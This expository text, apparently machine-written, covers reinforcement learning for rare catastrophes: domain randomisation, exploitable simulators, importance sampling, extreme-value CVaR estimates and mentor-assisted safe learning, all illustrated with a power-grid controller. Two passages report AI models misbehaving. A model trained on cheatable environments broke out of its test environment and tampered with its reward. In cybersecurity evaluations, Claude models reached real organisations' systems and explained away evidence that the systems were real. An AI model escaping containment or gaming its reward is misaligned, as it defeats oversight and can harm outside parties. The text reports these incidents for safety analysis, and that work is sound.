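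They tested the method on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. They varied the robot's mass, the damping and inertia of its joints, and the friction of the ground. A return above about 2,500 means the robot finished the episode without falling.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
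| many simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| many simulators, worst half | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| many simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| many simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

By that standard, the policy trained in a single simulator failed in more than half of the tests. Training on all runs gave the highest mean, but the policy still failed in more than a quarter of the tests. Training on the worst 10% lowered the mean by about 5% and cut failures to between 5% and 10% of the tests. Training on the worst half was no safer than training on everything, so a mild emphasis on bad cases may not make a policy safer. These percentages come from a grid of test parameters that the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often a real robot would fall.

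The policy was also somewhat robust to changes in parameters that had stayed fixed during training. When every training version had the same mass, it still coped with a broad range of other masses, though the range was narrower than when mass had varied too.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also let the agent correct its simulators from experience. After a run τ on the target system, which in their tests was another simulation, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each parameter set:

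$$P(\xi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;P(\xi)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\xi)$$

Even when the first guess was far off, the agent found a good policy after 11 runs, whereas a standard algorithm that learned from scratch on the target would have needed more than 20,000. The agent learned this quickly because every hop gave it information about mass and friction. In the grid, a fair day is equally probable under both storm risks, so it doesn't change the odds between them. A storm without a blackout has a probability of 99% under one figure and 99.9% under the other, which shifts the odds by less than 1%. The update is still correct, but it is slow. If both figures start out equally likely, it takes about 230 storms without a blackout, or about 63 years, before lean reserves look better.

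### Current practice, and how wide to make the range

Randomising the simulator's parameters is now routine. Engineers typically draw new parameters for every training episode, whereas some earlier methods fixed the set of simulator versions in advance, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026). *Physical AI* describes a variant that automatically widens each parameter's range once the policy performs well enough within the current one. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that use software tools, training them with noisy text, temporary service errors and irrelevant tools.

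*GzDRL* (2026) reports typical results for agents that balance a pendulum on a simulated drone. The drone's mass, inertia and motor response vary by up to 10% in either direction. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the agent trained with variation scored 643 on average, and the agent trained without it scored 440. The first agent had scored slightly lower during training, at 398 against 428.

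A range of 10% suits a quantity that engineers can weigh or time, but it is too narrow for the storm risk, where the plausible values differ by a factor of ten. If the builders estimated a risk of zero from the quiet decade, every version within 10% of that estimate also has a risk of zero. They need to spread the versions' storm risks evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example from 0.01% to 10%.

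*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that wide ranges cover larger errors but make learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. In the grid, a controller that prepares for a 10% risk per storm keeps full reserves even if the true risk is 0.1% and the extra reserves are a waste of money. Theory offers little help in choosing the range. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) reports that all the bounds its authors know of on the performance lost between simulator and reality assume at least a finite set of actions, which excludes most robots.

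### How a policy exploits the simulator's errors

A simulator's errors do more damage in training than in forecasting, because training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward in the simulator, even if the reward comes from an error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans its route through a maze using a world model, a simulator learned from recorded data. The model wrongly lets the agent pass through some of the walls, so the agent finds those walls and plans its route through them. Such errors are concentrated in situations with little recorded data, which include catastrophes.

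*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem through the ranking of policies. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)>J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')>J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

The grid simulator with a storm risk of 0.1% meets this definition. The simulator gives a lean day a value of +0.5, when the true value is −4, and correctly gives a day with full reserves a value of 0. Yet its forecast for any single day is off by less than 0.01 percentage points.

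The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable. If the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, for example by slightly changing the probability of each action, a simulator either ranks all policies correctly, gives them all the same value, or reverses the order of at least one pair. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. A simulator can rank every policy correctly in very simple cases. With only lean and full reserves to choose from, any simulated storm risk above 0.2% gives the right ranking, even if it is wrong by half. A correct ranking is much less likely with thousands of choices and many small errors.

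However, the theorem doesn't establish how serious a reversal is, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare ones may not matter in practice. The paper also shows that a short enough planning horizon rules out large reversals, but a short horizon leaves out delayed harm. It is useful for the grid's designer to ask which errors would change the choice of policy, since a low average error doesn't show this.

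Human judgement can repair some errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people two simulated sequences and asking which is more realistic. They warn against asking which is better, because people might then prefer the shortcut through the wall. Training makes the chosen sequence more probable under the world model, and they concentrate the questions on situations where several copies of the model disagree. In their experiments, a program that knew the true rules answered in place of people. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were chosen at random.

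The method works for obvious errors, such as a solid wall that lets things through, but nobody can tell by watching whether a cut-off device fails one time in four or one in 40. Copies of a model trained on the same quiet decade may also all predict that blackouts don't happen, and when their predictions match, nobody is asked about blackouts.

Flawed training environments are also common in industry. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reports that the company reviewed its training environments and flagged more than 10% as open to cheating, broken or misconfigured. To study the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model would break out of its test environment and tamper with its own reward. The same model did not misbehave to that degree before this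 training. An agent can therefore carry behavior it learned in a faulty simulator into situations without that fault.

### Checking the tail as well as the average

One common check compares the return the simulator predicts with the return the policy then earns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for a simulated swinging robot arm, with three trained versions and ten episodes each, and finds only small differences, which is reassuring about ordinary performance. But a grid simulator without blackouts would nearly always pass this check, because it predicts that lean reserves save 365 units a year, and on the real grid they save exactly that in 96.4% of years.

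The builders therefore have to test the rare outcomes separately. They can compare simulated line losses with the records, first for single lines and then for pairs. They can also simulate the weather and equipment of other grids that have had blackouts. If the simulated grid stays up every time, the simulator is probably missing a causal chain. They should also compare policies at several percentiles of return. In the hopping-robot tests, the policy trained on the worst 10% looks safe at the 10th percentile, with a return of 2,848, but fails at the 5th, with 1,618.

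These checks might all miss that the cut-off device fails more often in storms, so the builders can also calculate how wrong each doubtful number would have to be to change the decision. Lean reserves become the better choice if the risk per storm is below 0.2%. With the probabilities of the first two steps fixed at one in five each, the device would have to fail less than one time in 20. Engineers can't estimate the blackout risk from ten quiet years, but they can check in a test hall whether the device fails more often than that. How often the finished controller causes a blackout is a separate statistical question.

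### Keeping a simulated test isolated

A simulated test is harmless only if the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it added a fourth incident and revised that judgement, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, and now wants testers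 to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Telling an agent that a test is simulated therefore does not make the test safe, and it can also distort the result. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but always after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about what this implied for real systems. Engineers using a grid simulator should likewise confirm before each run that no command can reach a real switch.

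## Training when catastrophes are seldom in the data

An accurate grid simulator produces one blackout in 10,000 lean days, just as the real grid does, so an agent trained in it may learn almost nothing about blackouts. The agent also has to retain what it learns after it becomes cautious, when it encounters even fewer of them.

### How weak the signal is

Many algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient. For each sampled action, they calculate which small changes to the policy's parameters would make that action more likely, and multiply the result by the reward. The average of these products points in the direction that raises the expected reward.

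Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, calculated how noisy this average is when rewards are rare. They train language models on problems that a model almost never solves at first, so nearly every attempt earns zero. Their lemma holds for any reward term that is zero except on an event of probability ε, so it also applies to a blackout penalty. Let Z be one sample's contribution to the gradient in some direction. Because Z is zero unless the event occurs,

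$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{event}],\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid\text{event}]$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the mean divided by the root of the mean square:

$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{event}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid\text{event}]}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The last fraction cannot exceed 1, because a mean is never larger than the root of the mean square. The size of the penalty cancels out here too.

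On lean days, ε is 1 in 10,000, so the ratio is at most 0.01. Averaging n samples multiplies the ratio by √n, so the agent needs about 10,000 lean days to reach a ratio of 1. The agent saves 1 unit on every lean day, so the bound on the ratio for that saving is 100 times higher.

Suppose the agent updates its policy after every 2,000 lean days. Each batch has an 82% chance of containing no blackout, and batches without one push the policy towards lean reserves. The other 18% push it very hard in the opposite direction. Many training programs cap the size of a single update, which keeps training stable but removes most of that push. With a tight cap, the policy drifts towards lean reserves because most batches contain no blackout.

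Training on only the worst outcomes leaves even less data. If the designer uses the worst 0.1%, a batch of 2,000 episodes provides only two to train on.

Song and colleagues also prove that collecting more samples may not be enough. Under idealised conditions, in which all samples keep coming from the initial policy, rare successes may carry information about only a few of the directions in which a network's internal representation could change. Even the exact gradient then produces almost no change in the other directions. To give the learner more information, they have a second language model write a critique of each attempt, which the learner also trains to predict. On one logic puzzle, accuracy was 6% before training, 37% after training on the reward alone and 88% after training that included critiques. The equivalent for a grid would be information that arrives more often than blackouts,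 such as how close each storm came to causing one.

### Forgetting a disaster after learning to avoid it

The signal also fades as the agent improves. If the agent runs lean on only one day in 100, it causes one blackout in a million days.

An agent that stores its estimates in a table has a separate entry for each situation and changes that entry only when it visits the situation, so it does not forget. A neural network uses the same parameters for all situations, so training on safe situations can also change its predictions for dangerous ones. DQN trains on a memory of past experience, usually the most recent, so nothing corrects these changes once the last disaster has dropped out of that memory. Lipton and colleagues explain that keeping all past experience only postpones the problem, because disasters make up an ever smaller share of the memory.

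Adventure Seeker is a small game built to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. The player's position is between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step equals that position. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and a player who passes either end falls off. The best policy is to climb to a point short of the edge and then turn back. DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it drifted into always moving right, where the rewards are higher, and fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled at a constant failure rate.

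Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, gives the dangerous states a memory of their own. The training program

1. waits for a catastrophe, then stores the k states before it in a danger memory and the earlier states of that episode in a safe memory;
2. trains a second network, the fear model F, on equal numbers of states from the two memories, with a target of 1 for danger and 0 for safety;
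3. trains the main network Q, which estimates the return from each action, towards a target that includes a penalty for fear.

If the agent moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r, the target is

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

The danger memory keeps every entry, which is feasible because catastrophes are few. The weight λ rises gradually from zero to its full value because this made training more stable.

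A theorem limits the reward lost to this penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a share q of its steps in danger states. The best policy for the penalised objective then earns at most λq less per step than the best policy overall. With λ = 40 and q = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. The theorem assumes a correct fear model and does not limit the number of catastrophes.

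A second theorem covers a fear model learned from N examples. If the agent plans with the true discount factor, the bound on the lost reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The proof relies on a bound on the fear model's error rate:

$$3{,}200\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Here d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With d = 1,000, N must exceed 3.2 million before the bound falls below 100%, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a model trained on a few catastrophes.

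In experiments on Adventure Seeker with five steps of warning (k = 5), all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole they far outperformed plain DQN, but they needed k = 20 because five steps were too few. Lipton and colleagues also tried training DQN on stored catastrophes more often, without a fear model, but this did no better than plain DQN.

In three Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear outscored plain DQN agents in all three, and in Asteroids they also died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, plain DQN never scored within the time allowed. In Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear died about as often as plain DQN agents, perhaps because they had found a way to trade lives for points.

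Untrained agents die often in these games, so the fear model soon has plenty of examples. With a grid that has a blackout every 27 years, the danger memory would be empty for most of that time. In the original grid example, intrinsic fear would have no effect even after a blackout, because each morning starts in the same state whatever the agent chose the day before. The two memories would then contain identical states, and F would be ½ after either choice, so the penalty would not change which choice the agent prefers. Intrinsic fear is more useful for the transformer that fails 365 days after an overload, provided the agent can observe the overload and k is at least 365 days.

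### Producing rare events more often

In a simulator, the builders can make storms more frequent and correct for the extra storms with importance weights. If every second day is stormy, one lean day in 200 brings a blackout, and the bound on the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.07. The agent then reaches a ratio of 1 after about 200 lean days instead of 10,000.

Frank and colleagues build the weight into temporal-difference learning:

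$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big[\,w\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-V(s)\,\big]$$

Here w is the importance weight, the true probability of the day's weather divided by the simulated one.

Their algorithm also adjusts the simulated rate as it learns. It starts at one half and keeps two running estimates for each state: T, the part of the state's value that comes from rare events, and U, the part that comes from ordinary operation. It then sets the simulated rate to

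$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

but keeps it slightly away from 0 and 1, so that both kinds of step continue to occur. For a lean grid in which only the same day's result counts, T is 0.01 × (1 − 500) = −4.99 and U is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The simulator would therefore make 83% of days stormy. After 10,000 lean days the typical error in the value of a lean day is about 0.55 units, compared with 0.7 when half the days are stormy and 5 at the natural rate. The further gain is small because the simulator still brings down a lean grid in only one storm in 100.

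The builders need to know the event's true rate and be able to change that rate alone. The event must also be independent of what the agent does, which is true of storms but not of blackouts. A driving simulator could send children into the road more often, but it has no comparable setting for collisions that the car causes by misjudging a gap.

Frank and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the estimated values converge to the true ones when the agent stores them in a table. Their algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy, so a designer who wants to improve the policy has to alternate between evaluating it and changing it. The best storm rate for a lean policy may be wasteful for a cautious one.

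Weights work poorly when a loss depends on many days together, because the weight for a whole year is the product of 365 daily weights. The yearly weight always averages 1, but if half the days are stormy, its square averages about 10^106, which makes the estimate useless. If the builders only double the storm rate, to 2%, the square averages about 6. One-step temporal-difference learning avoids the product because it corrects one transition at a time.

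Song and colleagues had this problem with long texts, in which the weights multiply from word to word. Training was more stable and the results were better without the weights, because the noise they added did more harm than the bias from leaving them out. In the grid, that bias can be too large to accept. Suppose the penalty for a blackout is only 5,000 units, so that lean reserves are better on average. An agent that sees storms every second day and uses no weights would value a lean day at 1 − 0.005 × 5,000 = −24, when the true value is +0.5.

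The agent's estimation method also matters. For systems with a finite number of states, *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that least-squares temporal-difference learning, which fits all observed transitions at once, can reach a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than averaging whole episodes. One advantage is that it can pool experience from different routes to the same state. If storms, fires and maintenance can all leave the grid with two lines down, data from all three can be used to estimate the chance that the automatic cut-off then fails.

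### Searching for the cases that cause failure

Builders increase the storm rate because they know that storms cause blackouts, but in a complicated system they may not know which conditions to make more frequent. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) gives the example of large portfolios of complex financial options.

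The sampling rule can itself be learned. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, developed a way to do this for simulations in physics. They call one complete run of the system a trajectory ω and give it a weight W(ω). The weight is 1 if the trajectory shows the rare behaviour of interest, and smaller the further the trajectory is from showing it. If P is the original distribution, the target distribution is

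$$P_W(\omega)=\frac{W(\omega)\,P(\omega)}{\mathbb{E}_P[W]}$$

Rose and colleagues then use reinforcement learning to minimise the KL divergence from this distribution by adjusting the simulator's transition probabilities, so trajectories appear roughly in proportion to their probability under it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would produce only the trajectories with the highest weight.

One of their examples is a random walk that must end where it began without going below its starting point. An ordinary 100-step random walk does this in about one run in 640. A learned sampler can concentrate on such runs, and because it assigns a known probability to every transition, importance weights can still correct the results. But this approach requires control over all the simulator's transitions, while the method of Frank and colleagues requires control over only one rate.

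Adversarial training does not require the probabilities of rare events. A second program searches for situations where the current policy fails, and the designer adds them to the training data. In a power grid, the search might find that keeping low reserves leads to failure when a storm coincides with high demand and a line under repair. Testers run similar searches using learned predictors of failure, but they do so to measure how often a finished policy fails.

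A case found by an adversary shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. An agent that trains mostly on such cases in effect prepares for the worst situation the adversary can construct. If the adversary can disable any number of lines, no amount of reserves is enough and both choices look equally bad. The designer should therefore limit the adversary to plausible cases and weight each type by its estimated frequency. It is also sensible to keep old cases in permanent memory, since a network that trains only on the newest ones may forget how to handle the others.

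### Extrapolating from moderate losses

If the data contain no catastrophe and nobody can simulate one reliably, the remaining evidence is the losses that did occur. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for estimating very large losses from moderately large ones. Davar and colleagues believe they were the first to build it into reinforcement learning for general sequential problems.

The theory rests on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a loss X exceeds a sufficiently high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

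$$P(X-u\le y\mid X>u)\;\approx\;1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ is the shape parameter from the example of losses with no finite average. With these two numbers, CVaR at a level α beyond the threshold is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(X>u)}{1-\alpha}$$

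For ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ(1 + ln s), where s is the ratio of the share of losses above the threshold to the much smaller share that the designer wants to know about.

The simplest fit uses the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the observed excesses:

$$\hat\xi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right),\qquad \hat\sigma=\bar Y\,(1-\hat\xi)$$

Suppose 200 of 2,000 episodes lose more than 100 units, and their excesses have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 77.5. Then ξ is about 0.2 and σ about 48. For the worst 0.1% of episodes, s is 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the estimated CVaR is about 614 units. This estimate uses 200 episodes instead of only the worst two, but it is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With the same mean excess, the estimated CVaR would be 511 units for ξ = 0.1 and 756 for ξ = 0.3.

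Raising the threshold should in theory improve the Pareto approximation, but it leaves fewer losses above the threshold to fit, so the estimates become noisier. The threshold also has to change as the policy changes, so Davar and colleagues automated the choice. Their program tests 20 candidates, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of the losses, and picks a low one at which the Pareto fit is acceptable. If no candidate is acceptable, it falls back on the usual method of averaging the worst observed losses.

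To improve the policy, the program runs a batch of episodes and estimates CVaR from the fitted tail. It then changes one parameter slightly, reruns the batch with the same random numbers and the same threshold, and estimates CVaR again. The difference shows which way to move that parameter. Reusing the random numbers prevents random variation between batches from hiding the effect of the change. Each parameter needs its own batch in addition to the original one, so a network with 10,000 parameters would need 10,001 batches per update.

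Davar and colleagues first tested this method on a problem with one parameter and a known answer. They minimised the average of the worst 0.2% of losses, which ordinary averaging estimates from only four observations in each batch of 2,000. Fitting the tail led to the right parameter faster than ordinary averaging in all three versions of the problem, and its advantage grew as the tail got thicker. The test was ideal for the method because the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

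In the second, more realistic test, a financial institution has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price in 26 weeks. The institution protects itself by trading the share and a second option. Its policy has one parameter, the fraction of the first option's gamma that the second option offsets. Gamma is the rate at which an option's sensitivity to the share price changes as that price moves. Options are expensive in this simulated market, so it is best to offset only part of the gamma. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths for each setting found that the best fraction was about 0.60.

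With batches of 1,000 or 10,000 paths, fitting the tail gave much smaller errors than ordinary averaging in both the fraction and the estimated CVaR. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths, where the worst 0.1% is a single path. Neither method settled on the true best fraction, because both are biased when the batch is finite.

### Training a neural network on the fitted tail

Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the method to neural networks in October 2026. They write the whole CVaR estimate as a formula that software can differentiate, so one calculation gives the gradient for all parameters. The program still chooses the threshold by statistical tests and holds it fixed during each update. They prove that this gives the exact gradient of the sample estimate, as long as small changes in the policy don't move any loss across the threshold. That gradient may still be far from the gradient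 of the true CVaR.

In the main experiment, a network hedges a call option over 63 trading days. The share price starts at 100, and the option pays only if the price ends above 140. The price jumps about once every ten years on average, typically upwards by around 50%. The experiment compares two policies trained to minimise CVaR at the 99.9% level, with the same network, training paths and number of passes through the data. One trained on the fitted tail, and the other on the ordinary average of the worst losses.

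Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme ones chosen from the 0.1% of market outcomes in which the option pays the most. The table gives the hedging error, the loss left after hedging, so a negative number is a gain.

| Test paths | Measure | Ordinary average of the worst losses | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
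| Ordinary | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme | mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme | largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies are almost indistinguishable on ordinary paths, but the fitted tail reduces the mean error by 43% on extreme paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the second test covers only extreme markets, so it does not show that overall risk falls by as much. One path in 1,000 is this extreme, so a difference of 7.46 on these paths changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. The test also selects paths by the option's payoff, and a policy's own worst losses may fall on other paths.

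A separate comparison used four training runs for each method. During roughly the first 15 passes, the fitted tail reduced CVaR on validation data faster, and its runs differed less from one another. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaR, the quantity both were meant to minimise. This is another reason for caution, because the evidence that the fitted tail produces a better final policy comes mainly from the extreme paths.

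More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Pérez Mendoza and Godin repeated the training with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, and neither method improved steadily as the number of paths grew. The fitted tail did better than the other method on the extreme paths each time.

The fit can also understate very heavy tails. It relies on the variance of the excesses, which is finite only if ξ is below ½, and the program keeps its estimate of ξ between 0 and ½. If blackout costs have a ξ of 1, as in the example with no finite average, the true CVaR is infinite, but the program would still return a finite figure and train the policy on it.

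### When the catastrophe has a different cause

Extrapolation works only if moderate losses contain information about extreme ones. This is plausible in the hedging experiment, where about one simulated path in 40 contains a jump. 50,000 paths therefore contain about 1,250 jumps, and the smaller jumps help predict the effects of the larger ones.

In the model of rare events by Frank and colleagues, ordinary operation follows one set of transition probabilities, rare events follow another, and the rare states cannot be reached through ordinary operation. Data from ordinary operation therefore contain no information about what happens in the rare states, no matter how much the agent records.

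A grid can easily be like this. Suppose routine faults cost more than 50 units on 5% of days, and the excess above 50 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. The generalised Pareto distribution fits these losses perfectly with ξ = 0. For the worst 0.01% of days, s is 0.05/0.0001 = 500, and the formula gives

$$50+20\,(1+\ln 500)\approx 194$$

If the controller runs lean, however, the worst 0.01% of days are the blackouts, each with a loss of 50,000 units, so the estimate of 194 units is too low by a factor of more than 250. No test of fit can detect this from a batch without a blackout, because the routine losses do follow the fitted curve. Pérez Mendoza and Godin likewise warn that passing the test does not prove that the true tail has this form. If a batch of 2,000 days includes one blackout, the same calculation gives about 22,000 units, so the objective would swing between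 194 and 22,000 from one batch to the next.

The theorem still holds in this example, because it describes what happens as the threshold approaches the largest possible loss. A threshold high enough for the theorem to apply would be above the losses from all routine faults, and a batch of this size usually contains no losses that large.

Engineers can sometimes apply the fit to a quantity that rises gradually towards the catastrophe. In the grid, this could be how much reserve each storm uses. With records of 180 storms under full reserves, they could fit the largest amounts and estimate how often a storm would need more than lean reserves provide. That estimate would cover blackouts caused by a shortage of reserves, but not those caused by a cut-off device failing under load or a fault in the control software, since either can happen before much reserve is used. To learn about those causes,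 the agent needs examples from a simulator whose builders already know about them.

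## Learning on a real system where one mistake is final

A simulator can prepare the grid controller for the storms the simulator's builders know about. But if the controller keeps learning on the real grid, it will sometimes try actions whose results it can't predict, and those actions could cause a blackout. Theorists have proved many guarantees for this kind of learning, but nearly all assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

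### What average regret permits

These guarantees usually concern regret, the total reward a learner gives up compared with a reference policy, such as the best one. In a typical theorem, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so average regret per step approaches zero.

The controller that runs lean reserves until its first blackout and keeps full reserves from then on has an expected regret of 40,000 units. That averages about 1.1 units a day over a century and about 0.11 over a thousand years. The average approaches zero as T grows, so the controller meets the standard. It would still meet the standard if it took ten blackouts, or a thousand, to change its behavior, because any fixed total divided by T approaches zero.

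The argument fails if the blackout does permanent damage. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a "trap" if, once the agent reaches it, regret grows in proportion to time whatever the agent does next. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't guarantee a good result in both, because the only way to find out is to try an action, which may trap it.

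Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by resetting the agent after each episode. Other theorists compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. By that standard, an agent that has already ruined the grid is doing well, since no action could improve its position. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees, if they are general enough, eventually enter every trap they encounter. To avoid traps, the agent needs knowledge that doesn't come from its own trial and error, which it can get by asking someone.

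### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around such questions. In each round t the agent observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

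$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here π^m is the mentor's policy, which doesn't have to be the best possible.

The product of the payoffs is a much stricter measure than their average. An agent that takes a risk of 1 in 1,000 in each of 10,000 rounds has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero. Risk that the agent has already taken doesn't disappear as time passes, but the designers use T to set the algorithm's parameters, so an agent set up for a longer run is more careful from the start.

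The agent never observes the payoffs. On the real grid, operators can see whether a blackout happened but not how probable it was, so the agent learns about danger only from the mentor's answers.

To learn from those answers without asking every time, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one as the mentor's action there:

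$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Suppose the only input is the forecast wind speed and L is 0.00002 per km/h. If the agent copies the mentor's answer for a forecast that differed by 5 km/h, it adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the day's blackout risk. The inputs can be any numerical description of the situation, as long as risk changes gradually with distance in that description.

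### Why a few questions are not always enough

Even with local generalisation, no algorithm that rarely asks the mentor for help can be safe in every environment. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows L and all future situations in advance.

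In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The interval consists of many equal sections, each with its own correct action. Both actions are completely safe at the edges of a section, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to infer the correct action in the next. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections go without a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000. The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds, because with too few the agent could ask in each one, and with too many, local generalisation would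 make each mistake almost harmless.

### When asking for help is enough

The mentor in this construction follows a rule that becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by excluding such rules. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of two conditions must hold:

- the class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are "smooth", meaning that no small group of them is vastly more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution; or
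- the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a more demanding measure of simplicity that also covers situations chosen by an adversary.

Their algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar situations. In each round it works roughly as follows:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
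2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate policy according to the weights and looks at the action that this policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored answers for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds one it acts, and if not it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes down, and the test limits the danger of each one. If n numbers describe each situation, then over a run of length T the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). When n = 1, making the run 1,000 times as long reduces the bound on added risk to about one tenth and multiplies the number of questions by about 316, ignoring logarithmic factors.

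The result depends on local generalisation. Without it, a single wrong action could make catastrophe certain, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even with smooth situations and a finite VC dimension.

### Irreversible decision processes

The product of payoffs measures only survival, so it would favour full reserves, which are safer than lean ones, even if lean reserves saved a million units a day. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary reward. Its agent acts in a decision process with infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave, and nobody resets it.

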